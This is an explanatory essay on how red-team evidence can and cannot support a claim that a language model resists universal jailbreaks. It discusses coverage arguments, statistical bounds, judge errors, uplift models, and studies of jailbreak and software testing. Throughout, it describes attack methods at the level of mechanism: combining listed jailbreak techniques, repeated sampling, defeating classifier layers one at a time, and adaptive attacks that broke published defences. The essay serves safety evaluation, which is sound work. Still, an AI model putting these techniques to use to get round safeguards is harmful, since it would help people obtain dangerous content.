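Suppose all 125 paths on the invented company's list fail, and its testers find no successful attack in the open stage either. To support the company's claim, the testers could argue that the list left out no attack that works, or they could treat their attempts as a sample and estimate how often attacks succeed. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and neither fully proves the claim.

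### The argument from a list

The argument from the list has three premises:

1. **Coverage:** The list contains every attack path open to an outsider within the limits.
2. **Effort:** The testers tried each path hard enough that it would have worked if any outsider within the limits could make it work.
3. **Failure:** No path produced useful answers to more than 75 of the 100 requests.

If all three premises are true, no outsider within the limits can obtain a universal jailbreak on the version tested. The argument involves no probabilities, so in principle it could establish a universal claim. But it needs every premise to be true. If the list omits a path that works, the claim is false, whether the testers tried 125 paths or 8,000.

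Coverage is the hardest premise to defend because people tend to leave a lot off their lists and underestimate how much. Without that premise, the testers can still conclude that every listed path fails. That is useful to a customer who wants to know which attacks the safeguards withstand, but it is much less than the company claimed.

The effort premise is also demanding, because the company's claim covers every outsider, including those more skilled than its testers. Suppose that one professional jailbreaker in five could make a given path work within 40 hours. A single professional chosen at random would then fail 80% of the time, so the testers would probably record a failure for a path that refutes the claim. The company would need 14 professionals working independently on that path to have less than a 5% chance that they all fail. Testing 125 paths this way, with each professional spending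 40 hours on each path, would take 70,000 hours.

A language model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how quickly repetition changes the result. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

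Suppose an attack has a 3% chance of getting a useful answer each time a request is sent. If the tester sends 100 requests once each, the attack will get useful answers to about 3 of them. If the tester sends each request 50 times, it will get useful answers to about 78, which is enough to cross the company's threshold and refute the claim. The plan therefore has to fix the number of tries. A fair number would be as many as an outsider could make in 40 hours, after allowing for time lost to account bans.

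The failure premise depends on how accurately the judges grade answers. If the two biologists recognize only 80% of useful answers, an attack that gets 90 useful answers will score 72, and the testers will record it as a failure. Accepting useless answers could make a true claim appear false. An attack that gets 60 useful answers would score 80 if the judges accepted all 60 and half of the 40 useless ones. The testers can estimate both kinds of error by mixing in answers whose quality they already know.

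### Confidence as the removal of doubts

Engineers who certify medical devices or aircraft software have a similar problem. They write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some property such as safety. Readers must decide how much confidence the argument deserves. *Eliminative Induction*, a 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed judging this by counting the reasons for doubt that the engineers have removed. The approach, now usually called eliminative argumentation, goes back to Francis Bacon and borrows from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen.

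If the engineers have identified n reasons for doubt and eliminated i of them, their confidence is "i out of n", written i|n. Goodenough and colleagues stress that this is not a fraction, and that it has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. They call each reason for doubt a defeater and distinguish three kinds, which the company's testers could apply as follows:

| Kind of doubt | What it calls into question | Example |
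|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | Path 17 gives an outsider a universal jailbreak |
| Undermining | The evidence | The testers attacked an older version than the one on sale |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The list leaves out a path that works |

In their own example, engineers want to show that the keypad of a medical device won't cause people to enter wrong values. They think of three design errors: keys so close together that people press two at once, ambiguous markings, and a key that registers twice. They divide the doubt about ambiguous markings into six more specific doubts and eliminate four, giving a confidence of 4|6. The remaining two are that the people who tried the keypad may not have been typical users and may not have used it under typical conditions.

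On this view, a failed attack means nothing until someone has identified which doubt it removes. This is a useful rule for testers because, once they have tried a translated request thoroughly, trying 500 more wordings of it would not remove any doubt.

The count of eliminated doubts is easy to misread. Suppose the company's testers have 125 rebutting doubts (one for each path), two undermining doubts about the version and the judges, and the undercutting doubt about missing paths. If they eliminate all but the last, their confidence is 127|128. The remaining doubt may stand for dozens of working paths, even though the count looks nearly complete. Dividing the same attacks into 8,000 entries would have raised their confidence to 8,002|8,003 without making the model any safer.

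Goodenough and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they wrote that the total is "not so interesting" and that readers should look at the remaining doubts. A reader who learns that the testers could not rule out missing paths is better informed than one who sees only 127|128.

A more serious objection is that engineers can't count doubts that nobody has thought of. In slides titled *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defined confidence as "absence of doubt" and wrote that an eliminative argument identifies all sources of doubt. Engineers can aim for this, but they can't know when they have found them all. The 2013 paper concedes that people can always find further doubts, but argues that every safety argument is open to revision. It adds that engineers eventually decide they have dealt with enough doubts, and that the method makes this decision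 explicit so that others can review it.

That is a good reason to use eliminative argumentation for keeping records, but a weaker reason to measure confidence by the absence of doubt, because testers have no doubts about a path they have never thought of. Doubt about missing paths will shrink only if testers collect evidence about the list itself, for instance by having a second team write its own.

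The company also has reason not to turn 127|128 into "99% confident". In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve techniques for calculating numerical confidence in an assurance case. They found an example with an implausible result for nine of the techniques, and listed an empirical assessment for only two. Eliminative argumentation was not among the twelve, but its inventors offer no way to convert their counts into probabilities.

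### What a sample without successes can show

A sample does give a probability, though for a different claim. Suppose an automated red team draws 1,000 variants at random from a fixed collection, tries each on the 100 requests, and finds no universal jailbreak. If a share p of the collection works, the chance that 1,000 independent draws all fail is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. If more than 0.3% of the collection worked, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a success, so 0.3% is called the 95% upper bound on p. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound for any reasonably large sample.

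An upper bound of 0.3% leaves room for many successful attacks. Suppose the true rate is 0.01%. A test of 1,000 attempts would then produce no successes about 90% of the time. But if 10,000 outsiders each tried 100 variants after release, about 100 of their million attempts would succeed. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, or three million requests. The company's universal claim would require a bound of zero, which no number of attempts could establish.

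The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 1,000 variants consist of 50 wordings for each of 20 paths, and all the wordings of a path succeed or fail together, the testers have made only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 14%. Reporting the number of prompts without the number of paths can therefore make a small test look large.

Random sampling is more useful when it is applied to a sealed list. Trying all 8,000 entries at 40 hours each would take 320,000 hours, more than the company could manage, but its testers could try 300 entries chosen at random in up to 12,000 hours. If all 300 fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of listed paths that work is about 1%, or 80 paths. The testers could still claim little after trying such a small part of the list, because as many as 80 paths might still work and any one of them would make the company's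 claim false.

### Why an attacker is not a random draw

A success rate depends on the collection of attacks and how the red team samples from it, and an attacker may choose attacks quite differently. Suppose a working path accounts for 1 in 100,000 of the variants in the red team's collection. A test of 1,000 random attempts will miss it 99% of the time. An outsider who has read about the path on a forum might have a 1 in 10 chance of using it on each attempt, and so a 65% chance of trying it within the first ten. If the path isn't in the collection at all, the red team will never find it by sampling, however many attempts it makes.

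Attackers also learn from refusals, so their 500th attempt may be far more likely to succeed than their first. The formula uses a fixed p, so it gives the right answer for an attacker who learns nothing, the kind the company has least reason to worry about.

Releasing a model also changes the odds that someone will find a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues point out that many more people can then look for one, and that people with no harmful intentions may find one and share it. Each outsider may have only a small chance of finding an attack path, but if one of them publishes it, the others can use it too. FAR.AI's cost estimates for models it could not break are similarly limited because they apply to its own search procedure.

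### Estimating what remains unfound

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies methods from ecology to fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes and other unusual behaviour. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest can estimate how many species they have missed. Böhme treats each input as an individual insect and each kind of behaviour as a species. Earlier researchers had argued that finding nothing, even after a year of fuzzing, gives no confidence that the software is free of vulnerabilities. Böhme hoped to quantify the remaining risk.

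Rare finds help testers estimate what a search has missed. One of the simplest estimates, which I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Suppose the company's testers record 50 successful attacks in another test, and 5 of them are of kinds that appear only once. The chance that the next success will be of a new kind is then about 5/50, or 10%.

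This works because 5 of the 50 successes are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 49, so each of these would have been new if it had come last. The estimate treats the next success as another draw of the same sort. It doesn't show how many kinds remain unfound, because the 10% might belong to a single kind or be spread over thousands.

The company's test found no successes, so this version of the estimate can't be used. Böhme's approach suggests counting all kinds of behaviour instead of only successes. For example, the testers could classify 1,000 randomly drawn attempts by which safeguard stopped them and how. If just one kind of behaviour occurred only once, the chance that the next attempt produces any new behaviour is about 0.1%. A universal jailbreak would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next attempt produces one should be no higher. But the 0.1% is an estimate that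 depends on how finely the testers divide the behaviours, and it doesn't carry the 95% confidence of the 0.3% bound.

Böhme tested the estimates by running the fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. AFL learns from its earlier inputs, which violates the assumption that each draw is independent. The estimates were still reasonably accurate, and they improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs. This is encouraging for using them with automated jailbreak tools that also learn as they go. However, Böhme called the evaluation preliminary, and the estimates cover only what the same fuzzer could eventually find, not what a person with a different idea might find.

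Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) address this limitation in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They use the same calculation but replace the fuzzer with ordinary people trying out software before its release. If users ran into defects n times in total, and s of those defects were found by only one user, then s/n estimates the chance that the next encounter will be with an unreported defect. They call this an upper bound because it treats every defect seen once as evidence of an unlimited number of others, although some are ordinary defects that happened to turn up once.

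The estimate is an upper bound only on average, so an estimate from a single sample can be too low. In one simulation, the software had 20 equally common defects. With samples of 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples, so a developer who relied on one such sample would have underestimated the risk almost half the time. With samples of 100 encounters, the estimate was high enough in 89% of them.

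The method also requires records that many companies don't keep. The researchers warn against applying it to a curated list with one entry per defect, because the calculation depends on how often each defect recurs. If a company deletes duplicate jailbreak reports, every jailbreak will appear in its record once, and s/n will be 100% no matter how thorough the search was. The invented company should therefore log every repeat of a path that its testers or customers report, even though repeats add nothing to the list.

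Applying the estimate to attackers is harder to justify because they look for defects deliberately. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas observe that ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. This is true when people run into defects by accident, but an attacker will use the obscure menu if it leads to a jailbreak.

Their argument about hidden defects has the same weakness. Some defects are hidden behind others, as when a crash keeps users from reaching the next screen. The researchers argue that hidden defects add nothing to the bound, because users must get past the first defect to reach them. Similarly, an attacker who can't get past refusal training may be unable to reach a path through the company's output classifier. But if one person publishes a way past refusal training, thousands of others can start working on the classifier, and the earlier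 frequencies no longer apply.

### Estimating from two teams

The overlap between two independent searches gives another kind of estimate. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture, because they catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that software researchers have used it with independent inspectors to estimate how many faults a program contains.

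Suppose one of the company's teams finds 12 working paths and another finds 10, with 6 paths found by both. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it also found half of all the working paths, then its 10 are half of the total, so the total is 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the overlap: 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different paths, so about 4 remain unfound.

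This assumes that a path found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Teams with similar training will usually violate this assumption, because they find the same easy paths and miss the same hard ones. Suppose there are really 40 working paths, of which 10 are easy and 30 are hard, and each team finds three quarters of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones:

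| | Average result |
|---|---|
| Paths found by each team | 10.5 |
| Paths found by both teams | 5.9 |
| Different paths found in all | 15.1 |
| Estimated total | 18.6 |
| Estimated number unfound | 3.5 |
| True number unfound | 24.9 |

These results look almost the same as those in the first example, but the teams have missed about 25 paths instead of 4, and they could not tell this from their figures. The estimate is too low because the paths differ in difficulty, even though neither team copied from the other. Teams that exchange ideas or read the same papers will find even more of the same paths, so their estimate will be even lower.

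The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on images and the other on text, they may find only 2 paths in common, and the formula will give 12 × 10 / 2 = 60. The company should therefore choose teams with different backgrounds but give each the whole system to attack. Clymer and colleagues also recommend a diverse red team, because it explores more of the ways to evade the safeguards, and suggest recruiting participants through a public bounty programme as well as hiring contractors. Even then, the company would be wise to treat the estimate as a minimum, because a result of 0 unfound paths is poor evidence that the search is complete, although a result of 4 is good evidence that it is incomplete.

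### When success rates can be compared

Developers and researchers often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. They say a comparison is justified if the two rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence) and each rate estimates its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

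One of their examples is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The first attack had a reported success rate of 89% and the second 31%. But the researchers who reported these figures allowed the first attack 392 answers per request and counted it as successful if the most promising one was harmful. They allowed the second attack only one answer. The figures may still reflect a real difference between the attacks, but the extra tries could account for much of it.

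Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well repetition works without a jailbreak. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one 50 times, unaltered, to a version of Llama 2 set to give highly random answers. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had a reported success rate of 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap means little, but plain repetition evidently came close to a sophisticated attack. Current models are much harder to jailbreak, and these figures don't carry over to them, but unequal numbers of tries still affect comparisons between attacks.

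Some of the requests were also a poor test of safety, such as questions about how to use adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not in two, and they considered the other seven borderline. A high success rate in this category is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

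Even with the same requests and the same number of tries, a judge can make equally safe models look different. In one of the paper's examples, attacks on two models both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge recognizes 90% of the harmful answers from the first model but also flags 30% of its harmless ones, while the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%. The expected rate is the share of harmful answers times the first figure, plus the share of harmless answers times the second:

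- First model: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60
- Second model: 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46

Earlier researchers had noticed something similar with Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had an unusual way of responding safely that their judges often misclassified as compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack. The invented company would need to do the same when comparing its model before and after a repair, because new training may change how the model refuses.

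Success rates for lists are even harder to compare, since they also depend on how the testers divided the entries. If 2 of 24 paths succeed against one model and 2 of 125 against another, the second model may be stronger, or its testers may have divided the same attacks more finely. The rates are comparable only if the testers try the same list on both models, with the same effort and equally accurate judges. A single confirmed success needs no such comparison, because it refutes the company's claim by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible.

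### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

The example safety case (an assurance case about safety) by Clymer and colleagues concerns the extra harm that novices would cause with the assistant's help. They measure time rather than compare success rates. An "uplift model" converts the red team's record of requests fulfilled over time into an estimate of that harm.

The conversion uses several other quantities, most of which experts have to estimate:

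- **a**, the number of attempts to cause large-scale harm each year
- **D**, the expected damage if an attempt succeeds
- **T**, the time a novice is willing to spend before giving up, which varies from person to person
- **p(t)**, the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t
- **Q**, the number of requests a novice would make per week if the assistant had no safeguards
- **E(r)**, the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, which comes from the red team

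The annual risk is a × D × the average of p(T) over all novices. In the model, safeguards are assumed to slow a novice's requests without changing the requests or their order. Making r requests takes r/Q weeks without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) weeks with them, and the novice's chance of success after r requests is the same in both cases.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose half of all novices give up after 8 weeks and the other half after 24. Each would make 5 requests per week, and the red team needed 4 weeks of evasion to fulfil 20 requests and 12 weeks to fulfil 60. The safeguards thus double the time required. After 8 weeks, a novice has got only as far as someone without safeguards would get in 4, and after 24 weeks, only as far as someone would get in 12. The chances of success might be as follows:

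| | After 8 weeks | After 24 weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |

With 10 attempts per year, the assistant would add about 0.55 successful attempts a year without safeguards and about 0.2 with them. The developer multiplies each figure by D to get the added damage, then compares the result with a threshold chosen in advance. The developer could not have judged from red-team hours alone whether a delay of 12 weeks was enough. In this example, the safeguards remove almost two thirds of the added risk, even though a persistent novice can still get round them.

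This method also runs into difficulty when a red team fulfils no requests. If its members gave up after four weeks, the developer knows only that evasion would take them longer than that, and has to extrapolate to novices who might persist for 24 weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this extrapolation is difficult and recommend continuing the red-team work after release, with some members spending months on it and buying jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them.

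The red team's incentives also affect the estimate, since bored or cautious testers would make the safeguards look slower to evade than they are. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for success, replace those who do much worse than the others, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. They also would not let the developer train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the routine patching that would happen after release, because the safeguards might otherwise become good at stopping these particular people.

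The safety case depends on similar premises about coverage and effort. The developer must show that the assistant could cause serious harm only through the route under study, that the chosen requests are representative of what novices would ask when pursuing that route, and that red-team members are on average more capable than novices. The evidence for several of these premises is only expert judgment, and experts might overlook a route to harm as easily as the invented company's testers might overlook an attack path.

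Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. One assumption, that attempts are independent of each other, fails when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. They simulate this case separately as a sudden collapse of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold because novices needed time to use what they learned. A developer who promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time.

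The three-month figure comes from example values, and the one-month deadline is arbitrary. The researchers call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also warn that very cautious estimates could raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. AISI presents the safety case as one option among several. A developer could instead argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even without safeguards, or help society prepare for attacks, for example by making critical infrastructure harder to break into.

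Even if a 30-hour jailbreak refuted the invented company's claim, an uplift model might still show that the added risk was small, because few people would try and most would give up. This reasoning works only if causing harm takes much longer than finding the jailbreak. If a few answers could lead to a disaster within days, the developer would have no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

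## Listed attacks compared with open-ended attack in practice

A developer can't determine by calculation alone whether testers will find more by following a list or by attacking freely. Researchers have tried both approaches on the same systems, most directly in ordinary software security. For AI safeguards, the evidence comes from a large study of attacks drawn from a list, and from defences that withstood a fixed set of attacks but failed once attackers adapted to the defences.

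### Written tests and exploration of medical software

Penetration testers work in two main ways. In systematic testing, they write their tests in advance and carry them out step by step. This resembles a test by listing, except that the testers don't usually seal their plans. In exploratory testing, which resembles open-ended red teaming, they rely on their experience and follow up on what they notice along the way.

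*Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Austin, 2011) compared listed attacks with open-ended attack on OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR, two programs that store patient records. A follow-up, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013), added a third program, PatientOS. The testers ran the same 137 written tests from an earlier project on each program.

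Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a records system with nearly 4 million lines of code. They based 131 tests on a published standard of security requirements. In one test, an administrator tries to create an account with a very common password, which the program should reject. For the exploratory part, 62 students from a graduate security course each spent three hours looking for vulnerabilities, recording video of the session and describing their findings aloud.

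The earlier studies favoured written tests, and the later one favoured exploration. The figures for the earlier programs are in the order OpenEMR, Tolven eCHR, PatientOS:

| | Three earlier programs | OpenMRS |
|---|---|---|
| Written tests | 137 for each program | 131 |
| Exploratory testers | 6, 1 and 1 | 62 |
| Hours of exploration | 30, 15 and 14 | 186 |
| Vulnerabilities found with written tests | 63, 36 and 37 | 37 |
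| Vulnerabilities found by exploring | 12, 0 and 1 | 185 |
| Found per hour with written tests | 0.55, 0.94 and 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Found per hour by exploring | 0.40, 0 and 0.07 | 2.22 |

One reason for the reversal is that 62 explorers will find more than one or six would. But the number of vulnerabilities found per hour also rose. The students had an advantage when exploring because they did it at the end of the course, when they knew the program well, whereas they had written their first tests near the beginning. Also, 100 of the 185 vulnerabilities found in OpenMRS were cross-site scripting flaws, which are easy to find. These flaws let text that one user entered run as code in another user's browser.

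The rate of 2.22 per hour is also somewhat inflated. It is an average over individual students, who reported their own times, and it counts a flaw once for each student who found it. Together the students found 185 different vulnerabilities in 186 hours, or about one per hour.

Across the four programs, the rate for written tests ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 per hour, and the rate for exploration ranged from 0 to 2.22. Four programs are too few to be sure, but the results of exploration seem to depend much more than those of written tests on who does the testing and what there is to find.

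The results of written tests depend on what the tests cover. In the earlier studies, 58 of the 137 tests concerned logging, or recording who did what so that misuse can be traced. Logging flaws made up 99 of the 136 vulnerabilities found with those tests. For OpenMRS, only 5 of the 131 tests concerned logging, and the testers found 3 logging flaws.

In the earlier studies, written tests found 136 vulnerabilities and exploration found 13. Without the logging flaws, the counts are 37 and 13. The written tests also took longer, with the reported rates implying about 220 hours for them and 59 for exploration. If the logging tests took a proportionate share of that time, the testers found about 0.29 other vulnerabilities per hour with written tests and 0.22 by exploring. The difference is small, and the hours probably exclude the time already spent writing the tests.

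### How much the two searches overlapped

Austin found almost no vulnerability with more than one technique. Elder and colleagues, who also used two kinds of automated tool, found more overlap in OpenMRS. Of the 37 vulnerabilities they found with written tests, 11 were found no other way, as were 157 of the 185 they found by exploring.

These counts imply that both manual searches found the same 23 to 26 vulnerabilities. That overlap is about two thirds of what the written tests exposed, but only about one in eight of the vulnerabilities the explorers found. Capture-recapture would put the total number of vulnerabilities below 300, yet programs that scan source code found 822 that no other method found, most of them minor.

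The written tests covered more kinds of vulnerability. Elder and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities they found into the ten categories of a widely used classification, one of which was outside the scope of all their techniques. Testers found at least one vulnerability in each of the other nine categories with written tests, but in only seven by exploring. However, the two extra categories contain only one vulnerability, which the researchers counted in both. The evidence from login and account security is more convincing. Testers found 13 such flaws with written tests and 10 by exploring, even though the explorers found five times as many vulnerabilities overall.

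Either method would have refuted a claim that OpenMRS had no serious vulnerabilities. The choice of method would have mattered more for repairs. The written tests missed about 160 of the flaws that the explorers found, and the 62 explorers missed 11 to 14 that the written tests exposed, so a developer who relied on one method alone would have left the flaws it missed in place.

### Random and expert choices from one list of jailbreaks

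FAR.AI's study of July 2026 is closer to the invented company's situation, because it tested hosted language models with several layers of protection. Timm and colleagues began with 67 techniques of four kinds:

- **Core strategies (23)** carry the forbidden request, for example by placing it in a fictional document.
- **Augmentations (21)** make the model more likely to comply, for example through a false claim of authority.
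- **Transformations (17)** change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- **Follow-ups (6)** are fixed messages sent after the model's first answer.

The researchers adapted most of these from published work and online forums. They copied the mechanism but not the wording, because developers tend to block prompts that have circulated widely. A variant combines one core strategy with any set of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. Each of the 21 augmentations can be present or absent, which gives about 2 million possible sets, so 67 techniques can produce more than 100 million variants.

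The researchers tested two selections from this huge collection, both spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. A program drew 1,000 variants at random. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500, choosing the other techniques according to what had worked in the past.

They had 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying 1,500 variants on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so they filtered the variants in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

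1. Try the variant on 8 requests, and keep it if it succeeds on at least 4.
2. Try it on 24 different requests, and keep it if it succeeds on at least 12.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and count it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 54.

The first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model, a ninth of the full number. The filter discards few good attacks, because a variant that succeeds on 75% of requests passes the first stage about 97% of the time.

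The number of universal jailbreaks differed greatly between models and between the two selections:

| Model | Random selection (1,000) | Expert selection (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's variants were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both sets of variants drew on the same 67 techniques, and neither changed in response to the model's answers, so the difference came mainly from the expert's skill in combining techniques. The expert relied on a few techniques that each raised the success rate, while random variants often included some that had no effect or lowered it.

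Skill matters just as much when testers work through a sealed list. Suppose testers try ten variants of the entry "combine published techniques" on Gemini 3.1 Pro and give up if none is universal. If each of an unskilled tester's variants independently has a 1.8% chance of being universal, that tester will give up about 83% of the time and record the entry as a failure. A skilled tester whose variants each have a 46% chance will almost never give up.

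Timm and colleagues also asked whether the expert had found different weaknesses or exploited the same ones better. For the two weaker models, they compared the average success rates of random and expert variants in each of the five domains. The rank correlation across the ten combinations of model and domain was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They concluded that the expert had improved attacks on weaknesses that random search already exposed.

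That conclusion is plausible for weaknesses these techniques can reach. But the study compares two ways of choosing from a list of 67 techniques, not a list with an open-ended search, so the expert could not have exposed a weakness that required a technique outside the list. The correlation also uses averages for whole domains, so both selections could do best in the same domain while succeeding with different techniques.

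Leaving out adaptive attacks matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models for which no universal jailbreaks were found. Timm and colleagues write that attacks fixed in advance tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, where adaptive attacks can be particularly effective. They left adaptive attacks out because each one has to search against the live model, which would have been too expensive for so many variants and requests. Their results are therefore good evidence that the two models withstand combinations of known techniques, but weak evidence that they would withstand an attacker who studies their refusals.

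### Errors in judging the answers

The researchers had an AI model score each answer on how far it complied with the request, how relevant it was, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it scored high enough on all three. To check the scoring, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand, and reviewers later rechecked every disagreement. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

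Missing this many successes could hide some universal jailbreaks, because an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for its measured rate to average 75%.

The problem could be worse for biology, the subject of the invented company's claim, because the judge missed a third of the real successes there. The misses were evidently uneven. If they had been spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would have scored about 67%, but 10 of the expert's variants counted as universal for biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. The judge probably makes fewer mistakes on the clear, detailed answers that the best attacks produce. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but some of the attacks it tried may have been better than their scores.

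The hand-labelled answers provide some independent support for the claim that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were harder to jailbreak. They included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chosen at random from a preliminary test, and the reviewers found no real successes among them. But both models are older than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the sample contained no real successes, it also couldn't be used to measure how often the judge misses them on these companies' models.

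Neither the judge nor the reviewers checked whether the instructions were technically correct. A test of the company's claim would need its two biologists to check this, because a confident answer full of mistakes isn't useful to an attacker.

### What the cost estimates assume

Timm and colleagues estimate the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by multiplying the price of one attempt, the number of attempts per variant and the number of variants an attacker would have to try. They then adjust the result for variants that are nearly the same. Their attacker first tries each variant on 8 requests, then tests only the promising variants on about 100.

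For this attacker, a universal jailbreak in a given domain costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where random search found none. An attacker who skips the quick first check would pay between $719 and $954 on Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the company's $1,000 limit applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro, attackers would usually stay within it if they used the check and exceed it if they didn't. Because the claim covers every outsider, a test of it has to assume an attacker who uses the check.

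The cost of a successful attack also varies with luck. If the average cost is $1,900 and each dollar spent is equally likely to lead to a success, an attacker with $1,000 will succeed about 41% of the time. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated minimum for the average cost is about $14,200 in each domain. If the true average were exactly that, about 7% of attackers with $1,000 would still succeed. So even when the average cost is high, some outsiders may be able to refute the company's claim cheaply.

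The dollar amounts depend on choices such as the size of the first check, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried. The estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which someone starting from nothing would have to build.

### Defences that passed a fixed set of attacks and later failed

In October 2025, researchers reported breaking 12 recently proposed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). For most of these defences, the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

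According to these researchers, developers usually test a defence with a fixed set of harmful prompts or with weak automated searches not designed for it. The researchers instead adapted four general methods to each defence and put considerable resources into them. The methods were gradient descent, which uses a model's internal calculations to improve a prompt step by step; reinforcement learning, which rewards an attacking program for its successes; random search; and exploration guided by people.

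This is strong evidence against relying on old attacks to test a new defence. It is weaker evidence against listing attack paths, because all four methods are general and well known, so the inventors could have listed them before testing. For the most part, the inventors had not seriously tried to make the methods work against their particular defence. An entry such as "automated search that learns from refusals" would have covered some of the successful attacks, but only if a tester had put enough time and skill into it.

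The before-and-after figures cannot show how much of the increase came from adaptation, because the later attackers also spent more effort, may have been more skilled, and had no reason to hope the defences would hold.

In 2025, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a pipeline of input and output classifiers around a language model. The pipeline reduced the success rate of existing attacks to 0% on one set of dangerous requests. They then attacked it with a procedure called STACK, in which they looked for a way past each layer separately and combined the results, and the success rate rose to 71%. Because the same team attacked the same pipeline both times, the difference probably comes from the procedure.

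Attacking one layer at a time can take far fewer attempts than attacking all of them at once, as the three filters in the invented company's attack tree show. Suppose that 1 in 100 disguises gets past each filter, and that an attacker can combine a disguise for one filter with a disguise for another. An attacker who guesses all three at once will need about 100 × 100 × 100 = 1 million attempts, while one who can tell which filter blocked each attempt can solve them one by one in about 100 + 100 + 100 = 300. The company can make this harder by sending customers the same message whichever filter blocks them. Its testers should record which filter stopped each attempt and spend some of their 40 hours on each filter separately.

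An earlier case concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. In 2024, researchers developed a training method meant to stop people from restoring dangerous knowledge to such a model, and reported that it withstood many retraining attacks. Later that year, another group found that modest changes to the attacks, such as a different random seed, could defeat the protection. In the sealed list's terms, the first group had identified the right attack path but tested too few variants of it.

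The second group advised developers to make narrower claims about precisely described attackers. In 2025, other researchers instead removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data. This made the knowledge considerably harder to restore, although a model could still use it if a prompt supplied it.

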